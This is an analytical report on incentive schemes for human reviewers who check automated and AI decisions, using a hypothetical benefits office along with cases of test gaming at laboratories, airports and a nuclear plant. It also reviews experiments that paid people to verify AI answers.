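The benefits office could start by planting more kinds of error, in proportion to the harm each kind does. Suppose 14 of the software's 20 weekly errors use the wrong income year and cost the claimant $200 each, while the other 6 misread a medical report and cost $1,200 each. Medical errors then cause 72% of the harm, so if the office planted 50 errors a week, 36 would be medical.

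Marta would wrongly learn from that mix that medical errors are the more common kind, and the office would need 36 convincing medical errors every week. The office could instead plant 35 income errors and 15 medical ones, which matches the software's own mix, and pay $4 for each income error caught and $24 for each medical one. A reviewer who caught them all would still earn $500, as she would at a flat $10 each, but 72% of the money would be for medical errors. Hadjipanayi and colleagues' search experiments offer modest support for paying more for rare targets. But higher pay won't help a reviewer who can't understand the report, and no mix of planted errors covers an unfair rule.

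Paying for every error in a claim, not just the first, would give reviewers a reason to keep looking after they find one. Suppose the office plants errors in 5% of claims, 30% of those claims contain a second error, and a reviewer catches 60% of errors. At $10 per error, checking a new claim is worth 39 cents to her on average. Once she has found one planted error, looking for another in the same claim is worth $1.80. This incentive makes sense if the software's own errors cluster in the same way, but otherwise she will waste time searching claims she has already corrected.

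The office needs an audit for errors that it can't plant. A senior colleague could redo a random 50 of each reviewer's 1,000 weekly claims, with instructions to look for missing documents and doubtful rules. If such errors affect 0.5% of claims, the colleague would find about one a month per reviewer, far too few to base a bonus on. But in an office with 20 reviewers, six months of audits would find about 130 such errors. By comparing the six months before the bonus with the six months after, the office could probably tell if reviewers went from catching 60% of these errors to catching 40%.

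This would be a full-time job of 40 hours a week, even at the reviewers' normal pace. Auditing claims one by one would still not reveal that the software refuses too many people from one district. To see that, the colleague would have to pull a batch of claims from that district and read them together.

If the audit showed that other errors were getting less attention, the office could reduce the bonus. In the table, when the tasks compete, cutting it from $6 to $3 adds two hours for the unpaid kinds of error and takes four from the paid kinds. But if the tasks help each other, the same cut reduces the time spent on both. A small bonus may also fail to get someone like Paul to open his files. The office should therefore run the audit before it changes the amount.

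Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest dividing the work instead. In their model, the employer should give the easily measured tasks to one employee, with a strong bonus, and the rest to another, whose pay depends less on measured results. Marta could earn a bonus for checking income figures and arithmetic while a colleague on a fixed wage looked for missing forms, unfair rules and patterns across districts. With no bonus for any one task, the colleague would have no financial reason to neglect the others.

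This arrangement requires two people to open many of the same files. Separating the tasks in time would take less work. The office could set aside Friday afternoons for reading claims in batches by district, and promise that none of those claims would contain a planted error. Marta could then look for errors the office can't test for without losing any of her bonus.

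## How reviewers and employers game the test

Scores on planted errors can rise while reviewers miss as many natural errors as before. Reviewers may learn to recognise the planted errors, or someone may warn them of a test. Managers may choose easy errors or count the results generously. Gaming of this kind makes the score itself misleading. A reviewer who eases off once the bonus is safe, or who earns an accuracy bonus by repeating the software's answer, exploits the pay rule without falsifying the score.

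### Recognising planted errors

Checco, Bates and Demartini (2018), in *All That Glitters Is Gold*, found that cooperating online workers could recognise test questions when the employer drew them from a small pool. Suppose a reviewer recognises a share r of the planted errors, overrides all of those, and catches a share h of the rest by reading the files. The score is then

r + (1 − r)h

Marta catches 60% of errors by reading, so she would score 72% on the planted errors if she also recognised 30% of them as planted. Paul could gain more. If he could recognise 80% of the planted errors from something on the screen, he could score 80% without opening a file, and he would still miss every natural error. With a threshold of eight out of ten, he would earn the bonus in about two months out of three.

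Medical laboratories offer evidence of how much it matters whether people know which items are tests. Outside bodies send them samples whose contents the sender already knows, either openly or disguised as ordinary patient samples. American drug-testing laboratories did well on announced tests in the 1980s. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported accuracy of 90% to 95% among about 350 laboratories in one voluntary programme and 94.9% among 465 in another.

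Laboratories did much worse when they didn't know they were being tested. In 1985, Hansen, Caudill and Boone reported in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* on a blind study by the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), the US public health agency, of 13 laboratories that served methadone clinics. The best laboratory missed 5% of the samples containing morphine, and the worst missed all of them. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing*, a law review article, describes a CDC comparison of announced and blind tests in the same laboratories. Most had perfect scores on the announced tests but scored at least 27 percentage points lower on the blind ones. They had given the announced samples to their most experienced staff, analysed them repeatedly, or sent them to another laboratory.

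The announced tests therefore measured what the laboratories could do with special care, which ordinary patients' samples didn't get. Davis, Hawks and Blanke (1988), in *Assessment of laboratory quality in urine drug testing*, also checked for false alarms. They sent 50 volunteer laboratories drug-free urine and urine containing drugs at levels typical of casual use. Some samples were announced as tests and others were sent blind.

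The Houston Forensic Science Center, which analyses evidence for the city's police, began blind testing in 2015. Its analysts know that some of their cases are tests, but not which ones. By the end of 2018 they had completed 381 blind tests in toxicology, 141 in fingerprints and 25 in firearms, all with satisfactory results. With so few tests, the true error rate could still be as high as about 2% for fingerprints and about 11% for firearms.

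Few analysts in Houston reported recognising the tests. Fingerprint staff recognised 4 of their 141, and toxicologists fewer than 5% of their first 317. The clues often had little to do with the analysis itself, such as handwriting on the paperwork that was too neat, or nearly consecutive case numbers on several test samples in one rack. In a Dutch police laboratory, firearms examiners recognised 3 of 21 blind tests because each request combined cartridge cases from more than one gun, which was unusual in real casework.

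Houston's director encourages analysts to report such clues. Anyone who correctly identifies a blind test gets a $10 gift card, and anyone who is wrong owes him a dollar. The laboratory aims to make blind tests 5% of its cases. At that rate, random guesses would lose an average of 45 cents each. The bet pays on average only if an analyst is more than about 9% sure that a case is a test. Over four years the director gave out about a dozen cards and received a couple of dollars. The quality staff used what they learned to disguise later tests better.

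The same bet, with a gift card as the prize, would be too small if the benefits office planted 50 errors a week and paid Marta $10 for each one she caught. If a clue let her recognise them all, her weekly bonus would rise from $300 to $500, so reporting the clue would lose her $200 a week. The office might have to pay several hundred dollars for each new clue and let her keep her bonus for the errors already in her queue. It also couldn't assume that reviewers recognised only the tests they reported.

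An employer can check whether reviewers recognise planted errors by editing some correct decisions in the same way, much as the airport trial of the CTX 5000 scanner included harmless test bags. Marta overrides 5% of ordinary correct decisions, so she should override about 5 of 100 edited ones. If she overrides 20, the editing is probably influencing her. But signs of editing may only prompt her to read those files more carefully. She would then accept the edited correct decisions and pass this check, while still reading other claims less closely than her score suggests.

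### Learning about a test in advance

People who know a test is coming can prepare for it even if they can't recognise the test item. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs airport screening, has faced several investigations into warnings about covert tests.

At San Francisco airport, a private contractor does the screening under TSA supervision. *Review of Allegations Regarding San Francisco International Airport* (Department of Homeland Security Office of Inspector General, 2006) reports that between August 2003 and May 2004, control-room staff followed undercover testers on cameras and on foot and told screeners when one was approaching. Managers from TSA and the contractor directed them to do this. Managers ordered them to stop in May 2004, and the practice came to light only after a screener wrote a letter of complaint that November.

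In 2006, TSA headquarters sent many airports a description of people testing access controls, in an email to about 388 employees. Airline security staff had written the description, which included the testers' methods and the appearance of one tester. A senior official recalled the email within 14 minutes, but at least 187 people received it, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Investigation Concerning TSA's Compromise of Covert Testing Methods* (2009). Four of the recipients worked at airports still awaiting a test. The testers had 11 of their 14 airports left to visit, but nobody at TSA told them about the email, so they had no reason to change their methods.

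TSA argued that the duty officer had thought the testers might be impostors and had not meant to tip anyone off. The investigators rejected this explanation, partly because the message referred to government testing and TSA had not alerted the police or its own intelligence staff. They also pointed out that advance notice makes it impossible to compare airports fairly, since an airport that got the warning could outscore a better one that didn't.

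An earlier investigation found a similar problem at the airport in Jackson, Mississippi. The Picayune Item's *Report says Jackson TSA employees cheated on inspections* (2007) quotes the inspector general's conclusion that people at all levels of TSA there had received advance information, although its source was uncertain. Investigators then reviewed Jackson and five other airports. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *TSA's Management of Aviation Security Activities at Jackson-Evers International* (2008) makes 12 recommendations but does not suggest that the problems were common across TSA.

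Some of the most detailed evidence comes from Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee. In June 2003, guards there defended the site against four simulated attacks. Computer simulations had predicted that they would decisively lose two, but they won all four. The site manager was suspicious and asked for an investigation. *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004), by the Energy Department's Office of Inspector General, reports that two of the guards had seen the computer simulations the day before the attacks. The investigators concluded that the results were unreliable.

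The investigators also interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors. Several said that managers had been passing on details of tests since the mid-1980s, including which building the attackers would target and whether they would create a diversion. The investigators found this testimony compelling but had no documents to support it. Two employees named in the allegations denied them. They said that guards could mistake training focused on the plant's most vulnerable areas for advance warning if they didn't know why those areas had been chosen.

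A contractor supplied the guards, so it had an obvious reason to want good results. An evaluation plan determined its award fee, and the contract included a general objective to protect the site. To receive the full fee, the contractor also had to comply with all the department's regulations. The investigators recommended that officials consider the compromised test when deciding the fee. Test results could therefore have affected the contractor's income through the evaluation, but the report doesn't show a set payment for winning an exercise or give a formula linking results to the fee.

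When guards are warned about a test, their score measures how they perform when they know what to expect. A bad score is still useful, because guards who fail with a warning would probably fail without one too. A good score is much weaker evidence of how they perform on an ordinary night.

The benefits office plants errors every week, so it would be less vulnerable to advance warning of a test. A leaked list of claim numbers would be more serious. One sign of a leak would be a sudden, implausible improvement. For example, if Marta began to catch 95% of planted errors and her false alarm rate stayed at 5%, her sensitivity would rise from 1.9 to 3.3.

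The office could also keep half of the list from her manager. If she caught 45 of the 50 errors the manager knew about but only 30 of the other 50, the difference would be unlikely to arise by chance. The test would work only if both halves were equally difficult and nobody else had leaked the whole list.

### Choosing easy tests and scoring them generously

Suppose the office promises Marta's manager $2,000 a year if the team catches 80% of planted errors. The team catches 90% of planted income errors and 50% of planted medical ones. If the planted errors have the same mix as the software's own mistakes, 35 income errors and 15 medical ones in every 50, the team scores 78%. The manager can raise this to 86% by planting 45 income errors and 5 medical ones. The reviewers are no better at catching either kind of error, but they also earn larger bonuses, so they have little reason to object.

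Y-12's contractor had a similar conflict of interest. Its staff helped plan and develop the tests that its guards took, and its fee depended on an evaluation of its work. Former guards claimed that managers had replaced weaker guards with the best-prepared ones and kept extra armed staff on standby. A benefits manager could get the same result by sending most of the planted errors to Marta and few to Paul. A record of who received each planted error would reveal this, if the manager couldn't edit it.

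The employer may also prefer an easy test, since a high score helps persuade customers or officials that its reviewers are effective. But an employer who mainly wants to save on bonuses has an incentive to make the test hard. At $10 a catch, changing the mix from 35 income errors and 15 medical errors to 5 income and 45 medical would cut the average reviewer's weekly bonus from $390 to $270. Reviewers should therefore be able to see the planned mix and check afterwards that the office kept to it.

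According to *Preliminary Results from a Blind Testing Program in Firearms Examination*, managers in Houston's firearms section create the mock cases used to test their own section and decide on the expected answers. This work requires expert knowledge, and the section manager tries to include a range of difficulty. But a perfect score would be more convincing if someone outside the section had chosen the cases.

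The way a tester counts uncertain answers can matter even more. From December 2015 to June 2021, the Houston firearms section completed 51 blind cases with no unsatisfactory result, but its examiners answered "inconclusive" in about 40% of the comparisons that had a definite right answer. That may be the honest answer when a bullet is badly marked, and a wrong match could help to convict an innocent person. Still, someone told only that there were no unsatisfactory results would overestimate how often the examiners gave the right answer. The benefits office would have the same problem if it let reviewers refer difficult claims to a colleague and left those claims out of the score.

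Houston's scoring is also strict in that an examiner who gets one of ten cartridge casings wrong is marked wrong on the whole case. An examiner who was right about 95% of casings would get only about 60% of such cases entirely right. Two laboratories with equally good examiners could therefore report very different scores if one counted cases and the other counted comparisons.

Managers can also change a score after the test. If Marta catches 30 of 50 planted errors and her manager strikes out ten of the misses as unfair, her score rises from 60% to 75%. Some planted errors will be faulty, so the office needs a way to remove them. Someone who doesn't know which reviewers missed an error should decide whether it was fair, and the office should report how many planted errors it removed.

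Employees may cheat when their managers expect scores above the pass mark. In January 2014, the US Air Force disclosed that officers who operated nuclear missiles at a base in Montana had shared answers to their monthly proficiency tests. The pass mark was 90%, but an inquiry published that March found that officers felt they needed perfect or near-perfect scores because commanders used the results when deciding on promotions. The Air Force removed nine commanders, though it did not accuse them of taking part in the cheating, and later made the tests pass-or-fail.

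Demanding perfect scores can be unreasonable. An officer who knew the answers to 97% of possible questions would pass a 30-question test with a 90% pass mark about 99% of the time, but would get a perfect score only about 40% of the time. The chance of 12 perfect scores in a row would be about 1 in 58,000. If many officers have such records, the tests are probably very easy or the officers are getting help. Commanders who rewarded these records would also tend to promote officers who cheated over equally good officers who didn't.

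When a test is pass-or-fail, reviewers who expect to pass have no reason to cheat for a higher score, but those who expect to fail still have a reason to cheat. An employer that records only whether reviewers passed also can't tell whether the average score is rising or which errors they miss.

### Countermeasures and their limits

New planted errors are harder for reviewers to recognize as planted, and reusing the software's past mistakes, as Yin and colleagues suggest, keeps them realistic. However, the office knows only about the mistakes someone found. If its reviewers catch 70% of natural income errors and 37% of natural medical ones, income errors would make up about 82% of a library built from their catches, although they make up only 70% of the software's errors. The medical errors in the library would also tend to be the easier ones to catch. Adding errors found on appeal or in a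 senior colleague's audit would help to include those the reviewers missed.

The office would also need many planted errors. If 20 reviewers each saw 50 different ones a week, it would have to plant 1,000. If it showed each error once to every reviewer, it would need only 50 new ones a week, but reviewers could warn each other about the ones they had already seen. Houston's laboratory similarly uses each volunteer's fingerprints for at most one test per examiner, then finds new volunteers. Replacing the errors often makes scores harder to compare, because a fall may mean only that the new errors are harder.

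A separate testing unit can keep managers from choosing or leaking the tests. Houston's quality division, which submits the mock cases, is independent of the sections that analyse evidence and reports directly to the laboratory's leadership. But a separate unit may not know enough about the work to write good tests by itself.

This caused a second failure at Y-12. After protesters broke into the plant in July 2012, federal inspectors prepared a written test for the guards. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) explains that the inspectors sent the test to the plant's main contractor to check its accuracy, because federal officials at such sites often lacked detailed knowledge of the guards' work. The contractor forwarded it to the guard company, where supervisors distributed it, with the answers, as a training aid. An inspector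 discovered the leak when he happened to see a copy in a patrol vehicle the night before the test.

The guard company's staff said they had not intended to cheat, which the investigators found hard to believe. The benefits office could reduce the risk of similar cheating by having experienced reviewers from another office check a pool of planted errors, from which the testing unit would later choose the ones to use. Those reviewers would have to be kept from any contact with the reviewers being tested, which may be difficult in a small organisation.

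An independent unit also needs permission to share what it finds. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that the Department of Homeland Security restricted the findings of covert airport tests in September 2025. The inspector general complained that he could no longer discuss them properly with TSA, the agency that had to fix the weaknesses. If a benefits office kept its test results equally secret, it could protect future tests but leave reviewers repeating the same mistakes.

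Blind delivery prevents reviewers from identifying a test by the way it arrives. Houston's mock cases have real police case numbers and the names of officers who have agreed to take part, and they pass through the same property room as real evidence. Analysts communicate with the police through case managers, so they can't ask an officer directly about a case they suspect is a test.

However, every such arrangement needs people who know the secret. Houston began telling some case managers which samples were tests after one of them unknowingly put several in the same rack. Airport investigators still tell each airport's federal security director about tests in advance, to avoid conflicts with airport operations. At the benefits office, someone would have to know which decisions to restore after the test. Software could do this instead, but whoever maintained it could still see the list.

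### Comparing planted with natural errors

None of these measures proves that reviewers who score well on planted errors also detect natural ones well. The office can test this with the weekly audit of 50 random claims per reviewer, as long as the senior colleague doesn't see the reviewers' answers. The office should draw the sample after the reviewers have finished and leave out claims with planted errors. With 20 reviewers, the colleague would redo 10,000 claims in ten weeks.

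Over the same period, the manager has used the easy mix, in which 45 of every 50 planted errors are income errors and 5 are medical. The table compares the results.

| Kind of error | Planted errors | Share caught | Natural errors in sample | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong income year | 9,000 | 90% | 140 | 70% |
| Misread medical report | 1,000 | 50% | 60 | 37% |
| All errors | 10,000 | 86% | 200 | 60% |

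The score on planted errors overstates how well reviewers catch natural ones by 26 percentage points. Eight of those points arise because the planted errors included more of the easy kinds. Had they matched the software's own mix, the reviewers would have scored 78%. The other 18 points remain when the office compares errors of the same kind. Reviewers may have recognised the planted errors or been warned about them, or the planted errors may have been more obvious.

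To test whether reviewers recognize the planted errors or have learned about them through a leak, a separate unit could replace half of them with new ones of similar difficulty and keep the new ones secret from managers. If reviewers caught 78% of the old errors but only 60% of the new ones, after adjusting for the mix of errors, recognition or a leak would be the likely cause. If they caught 78% of both, the planted errors would probably be too obvious, though both sets might also share a clue that shows they were planted.

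With 200 natural errors, the margin of error on the 60% is about 7 points either way, so chance can't easily explain an 18-point gap. But Marta's share of the sample would contain only about ten natural errors, and if she had caught six of them, her true detection rate could be anywhere from 26% to 88%. The comparison can show whether the test is a good measure for the whole office, but it is too imprecise to determine one reviewer's bonus.

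The senior colleague will miss some errors too. If the colleague found 95% of the income errors and 70% of the medical ones, the sample would appear to contain 175 errors, and the reviewers would seem to have caught 62% of them instead of 60%. Adding errors that only the reviewers had found would worsen the estimate, raising it to 64%. The bias would be larger if the colleague tended to miss errors in the same difficult files as the reviewers. A second colleague could redo part of the sample to estimate how much the first one missed.

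The office should run the same check before it introduces a bonus. If reviewers caught 60% of natural errors both before and after, while their score on planted errors rose from 60% to 86%, the office would have little evidence that the bonus had helped claimants. With ten weeks of checks before the bonus and ten weeks after, the office would usually detect a 14-point improvement in the share of natural errors caught, but could easily miss a 5-point one. To detect a 7-point improvement as reliably as a 14-point one, it would have to redo four times as many claims, which would take senior colleagues about 1,600 hours before the bonus and another 1,600 after.

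## Experiments that paid people to check AI output

In most experiments on bonuses, people search or proofread something, with no automated answer to accept. A few researchers have varied the pay of people who were shown an AI's answer. Pay changed how often people accepted the AI's answers in two of these experiments and made little or no difference in two others.

### When accepting pays better than thinking

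Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat overreliance as a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they would gain by getting it right, so higher pay should make them check more. They tested this with mazes that had four possible exits, only one of them real. An AI suggested an exit, and the researchers normally made the suggestion wrong on a fifth of the mazes. According to Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, people in the maze study relied less on wrong suggestions when they could earn more for good performance.

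Some people in the maze task saw the AI's suggested path highlighted, which made checking easier because a wrong path visibly ran through a wall. In the largest mazes, which are tedious to solve by eye, the highlighting made people accept fewer wrong answers. It made no difference in the smaller mazes.

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, put a similar idea into a formula. Let P_AI be the chance that the AI's answer is right and P_H the chance that the person would be right alone. A right answer earns γ, a wrong one costs β, and working out the answer takes effort worth λ. Someone who wants to earn as much as possible, after subtracting effort, accepts the AI's answer when

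P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β)

If thinking took no effort, people would accept an AI's answer only when the AI was at least as likely as they were to be right. Because thinking does take effort, they would also accept answers from an AI that is somewhat less accurate than they are. The largest gap in accuracy they would accept is the value of the effort saved divided by the reward for a right answer. Suppose a right answer earns 6p, a wrong one costs nothing, and thinking takes effort worth 1p. The largest gap is then 1/6, or about 17 percentage points, so someone who would be right 65% of the time would accept the answer of an AI that is right only 50% of the time. If a right answer earns 60p, the largest gap is less than 2 points.

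The software at the benefits office is right 98% of the time, so even a reviewer who never made a mistake would correct only 2% of claims. She would do better to accept everything if the effort of reading a claim outweighed 2% of what she stood to gain or lose on it.

Holstein and colleagues propose a bonus, θ, for people who choose to work out the answer themselves and get it right. The condition becomes

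P_AI ≥ P_H + (θP_H − λ) / (γ + β)

The bonus θ cancels the effect of effort when it equals λ/P_H, the value a person puts on their effort divided by their chance of being right. For someone who is right half the time and values their effort at 1p, that is 2p. A larger bonus makes people rely too little on the AI. With a reward of 3p and a bonus of 3p, the same person would reject the answer of an AI that was right 65% of the time in favour of their own, which was right 50% of the time. To set the right bonus, an employer would therefore need to know how hard each person finds each item, which Holstein and colleagues acknowledge is difficult to observe.

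### Three pay rules with the same maximum

The experiment included 180 people in the United States, recruited through Prolific, with 60 under each of three pay rules. Everyone had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. For each photograph, they saw the AI's answer and its confidence on a four-step scale. They could accept the answer or go to a second screen and pick a category themselves.

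The researchers chose images on which the AI was right about half the time. On ten of them, people usually did better than the AI, on ten the AI usually did better, and on the rest the two were about equal. Under each rule, participants could earn up to £1.80 on top of a fixed £1.

| Pay rule | Right answer accepted from the AI | Right answer after choosing to solve |
|---|---|---|
| Flat rate | 6p | 6p |
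| Bonus on every image | 3p | 6p |
| Bonus only where the AI's confidence was low | 3p | 9p if confidence was below 50%, otherwise 3p |

The next table gives the main results. "Accepted" means that the person took the AI's answer without choosing to solve the image.

| Result | Flat rate | Bonus on every image | Bonus at low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all images | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
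| Accepted, all images | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Accepted where people usually beat the AI | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| Accuracy where the AI usually beats people | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| Accepted where the AI usually beats people | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| Images completed, out of 30 | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced how often people accepted the AI's answer, but much of the reduction came on images where accepting was the right choice. People on the flat rate already rejected most of the AI's answers on images where they could do better than the AI, probably because they could see that its confidence was low. The bonuses lowered acceptance by only 7 to 9 percentage points on those images, compared with 21 to 44 points on images where the AI was more accurate than they were.

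The figures of 13.0% and 19.9% probably exaggerate the fall. The researchers gave more weight to people whose acceptance rate they could estimate precisely, and their formula gives the most weight to people who accepted almost everything or almost nothing. The fall is still large when the reported rates are averaged across the three kinds of image: about 21% for the bonus on every image, 33% for the targeted bonus and 48% for the flat rate.

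The differences in overall accuracy may be due to chance. Holstein and colleagues report them as highly significant, but they are only about a tenth of a standard deviation. With 60 people in each group, a difference of that size should produce a test statistic of about 0.5. The paper reports values of 5 and 6, which would require around 7,000 people in each group. The weighting is a likely cause, if the analysis in effect counted the weights as extra participants. By the same arithmetic, the rise from 49.9% to 57.3% on images where people usually beat the AI would not be significant either, though it is large enough to be worth testing again.

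People on the targeted bonus rated their mental workload higher, at about 4.6 on average compared with 4.2 on the flat rate, and completed the fewest images. The shortfall of 1.7 images against the flat rate could be chance, but the gap between the two bonus groups is less likely to be. Multiplying accuracy by images completed gives about 15.4 right answers in five minutes for the targeted bonus, 16.3 for the flat rate and 17.0 for the bonus on every image. An office with a backlog of claims might therefore prefer the flat rate to the targeted bonus, even if the gain in accuracy were real.

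The bonus on every image was more generous than the researchers had intended. They set it at 3p so that someone who solved every image would earn as much as someone who accepted every answer. They assumed that each image took 20 seconds to solve, which would limit people to 15 in the time allowed. But people with this bonus chose to solve most of their images and still completed 27, at about 11 seconds each. At that speed, someone who solved everything and was right half the time would earn about 81p, while someone who accepted everything would earn 45p.

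### Collecting the bonus by repeating the AI's answer

People could also collect the bonus without solving anything. Anyone who chose to solve an image received the bonus for a right answer, even if it matched the AI's. The second screen no longer displayed the AI's answer, but people had just seen it and only had to remember one word. Under the rule that offered a bonus on every image, repeating the AI's right answer paid twice as much as accepting it.

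In the paper, people on the flat rate chose to solve an image and then matched the AI's answer 17.3% of the time, though they had no financial reason to do so. This happened 45.4% of the time with a bonus on every image and 31.8% of the time with the targeted bonus. Holstein and colleagues interpret the increase as gaming.

Honest agreement with the AI would also raise the measure of gaming. Suppose someone recognises a dog in a distorted image and sees that the AI's answer is also "dog". On the flat rate, they would probably accept that answer to save time. With a bonus, they would choose to solve the image and type "dog". This would count as gaming, even though they had done the thinking that the bonus is supposed to reward.

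The paper also doesn't state whether the percentages refer to all images or only to those that people chose to solve. If they refer to all images, part of the increase occurred simply because people chose to solve more of them (87%, up from 49.5%). If people had matched the AI on the same fraction of the images they solved as before, the measure would still have risen from 17.3% to about 30%.

The images on which the AI usually beats people provide better evidence. The AI was right on these, while earlier volunteers had mostly disagreed about them. On the flat rate, people accepted 73.4% of the AI's answers and got 81.4% of the images right, so they were right on roughly 30% of those they chose to solve. With a bonus on every image, that figure rose to about 77%. An extra 3p is very unlikely to make people that much better at recognising distorted photographs, so most of the additional right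 answers probably came from people who would have accepted the AI's answer on the flat rate and now entered it themselves. Some of them may have looked again with the AI's answer in mind and honestly seen what it described.

Participants' comments were mixed. One wrote that they would tend to solve the task themselves to get the bonus "even if the AI's recommendation was correct". Another took the extra money when they were "pretty sure" and the AI agreed, which is closer to honest agreement than to copying. The comments leave little doubt that people chose the second screen for the money, but they are weaker evidence that people did so without thinking about the task.

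Either way, an employer can't use the fall in acceptance to measure how much more people thought, because much of it may have come from people rejecting more AI output without thinking more about it.

The loophole would be worse at the benefits office, because copying the software pays better when it is more reliable. Suppose the office paid Paul 50 cents for each claim he marked as "assessed independently" and decided correctly. He could mark all 1,000 claims that way, agree with the software every time and collect $490 a week.

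The office could hide the software's decision until Paul had entered his own. Jain and colleagues cite research in which people relied less on an AI when they had to commit to an answer before seeing its advice. But Paul would then have to work out every claim from scratch, and the office would lose most of the time the software had saved. A bonus for catching planted errors closes the loophole with less lost time, since a reviewer who repeats the software's answer gets every planted error wrong.

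### Paying for low-confidence items

The targeted rule offered a bonus only on images where the AI was least likely to be right, so copying its answer was less profitable. The rule also shifted people's effort to those images. They accepted about 10% of the AI's answers where a bonus was available and 45% where it wasn't. But their accuracy on the images with a bonus was only 53.7%, compared with 52.4% for people on the flat rate who saw the same images.

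Agarwal and colleagues provide some support for concentrating on uncertain cases. Their fact-checking experiment varied what people saw from the AI, not how much they earned. They measured effort by the time people spent on each statement, whether they clicked a link to a web search, and whether they reported using an outside source. People put in less effort on statements where the AI was confident, but this had only a small effect on the quality of their own information. They also did worse on those statements than if they had simply followed the AI. A bonus that restored their effort on those statements would have achieved little, and one that encouraged them to override the AI might have done harm.

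That result depends on the AI's confidence being a good guide to its accuracy. Holstein and colleagues adjusted the confidence scores so that answers with higher scores were right more often, and they advise employers to verify this before using such a bonus. If the benefits office's software used the wrong income year with high confidence, a bonus on low-confidence claims would draw reviewers' attention away from those errors. The office could plant some errors in high-confidence claims and pay reviewers for catching those too, without showing which claims carried a bonus.

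Human effort can also add less as the AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues ran their fact-checking experiment with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, then estimated the results with the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol. The best policy still sent some statements to people, but its estimated accuracy was barely higher than that of the AI alone. The estimate is based on the behaviour of the original participants, who never saw the newer model's predictions.

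### An extra hour's pay for accuracy

Jain and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, tested a much larger bonus on a harder task. They asked online workers to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini chatbot were factually accurate. A separate AI had already checked each sentence by searching the web. The main comparison covers 280 sentences on which this checker was unsure, and its verdicts were correct for 60% of them. Some workers saw the checker's search results and selected quotations, some also saw its reasoning and verdict, and others got no help from it.

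Workers in the bonus groups could earn an extra hour's wage as a bonus if they rated at least six sentences and got at least 80% of their ratings right. Without help from the checker, average accuracy was 67.3% with no bonus and 68.9% with one, a difference that chance could easily explain.

The bonus seemed to help more on sentences the checker had got wrong, where accuracy rose from 61.4% to 67.1%. These workers never saw the checker's verdicts, so they can't have improved by relying on it less. Those sentences were also harder for people, and workers with a bonus may have searched for longer before answering. The result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049) and was one of several comparisons, so it needs to be replicated.

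Among workers who had help, the bonus made no significant difference. Those who saw search results and quotations scored 73.3% without the bonus and 72.4% with it. Those who saw the checker's reasoning and verdict still relied on it too much. When the verdict was wrong, they did much worse than workers without help, even though both groups could earn the bonus.

The comparisons for workers with help are less reliable because the researchers ran the bonus groups a week later than the others, and the pool of workers got better at the task over time. In a later round, people without help or a bonus scored 74.1% on the same 280 sentences, up from 67.3%. That improvement should have favoured the later bonus groups, but the checker's help also became less useful as people gained experience, so the delay could have pushed the results in either direction. The comparison for workers without help doesn't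 have this problem, because those groups worked at the same time.

People did respond to the money, since the bonus groups spent longer on each sentence. Under the threshold, rating fewer sentences also improved their chance of a bonus. Workers rated about 14 sentences an hour in the main experiments. Someone who was right 67% of the time would have had an 11% chance of getting at least 12 of those 14 right, but a slower worker with the same accuracy who rated only six would have had a 36% chance of getting at least five right. An office that set a threshold like this without fixing the number of tests would pay reviewers to work slowly, whether or not they checked more carefully.

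### A prize for the most accurate tenth

The largest of these experiments found no benefit from a bonus. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and planted errors like those a real language model had made on the same task. Each person saw ten tables, one at a time, and said whether the AI's figure was correct. The analysis covered the last seven tables, four of which contained an error.

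Half of the participants learned before they started that the most accurate 10% would get 75p on top of the £1.95 for the task. The offer had no meaningful effect on accuracy or on the share of planted errors that people missed. People offered the bonus flagged slightly more figures as wrong, including correct ones, but the difference was too small to matter. Each group had well over a thousand people, so chance is unlikely to have hidden a large improvement.

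This is good evidence against that particular bonus, but it was a weak incentive. A typical participant had about a one-in-ten chance of winning 75p, worth 7.5p on average, or less than 4% of the basic payment. Beck and colleagues suggest that the amount may have been too small, or that people thought they had no real chance of finishing in the top tenth.

They also suggest that participants were already doing their best and were limited by the task, which sometimes required knowledge of accounting rules that more money would not have given them. People caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counted. In one table the AI's figure was right, but recognising this required knowledge of two methods of emissions accounting, and only 21%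 of people accepted it.

The experiment also tested a common way to discourage false alarms. Half of the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they flagged an error, while the others only had to say that the AI was wrong. Those who had to enter a figure flagged fewer items, raising fewer false alarms but missing more real errors. Overall accuracy was about the same in both groups after the researchers adjusted for other differences. The benefits office could expect the same trade-off if it paid only for overrides that included the correct payment amount.

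People's attitudes predicted their performance better than the bonus did. Before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered a survey about AI. The more sceptical respondents caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also raised more false alarms. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that scepticism improved performance. An office that hired only sceptics might also get more false alarms than it wanted.

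Showing people errors at the start did not make them more attentive. The first three suggestions were all wrong for half of the participants and all right for the others, yet the two groups performed almost identically on the remaining seven. A longer job might give a different result, since most people would need more than three examples to decide how far to trust a system they used every day.

### Why the results differ

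The table compares the four experiments that tested pay.

| Experiment | Task | How often the AI was wrong | Extra pay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vasconcelos and colleagues | Mazes | Normally 20% | A larger reward for performance | Less overreliance |
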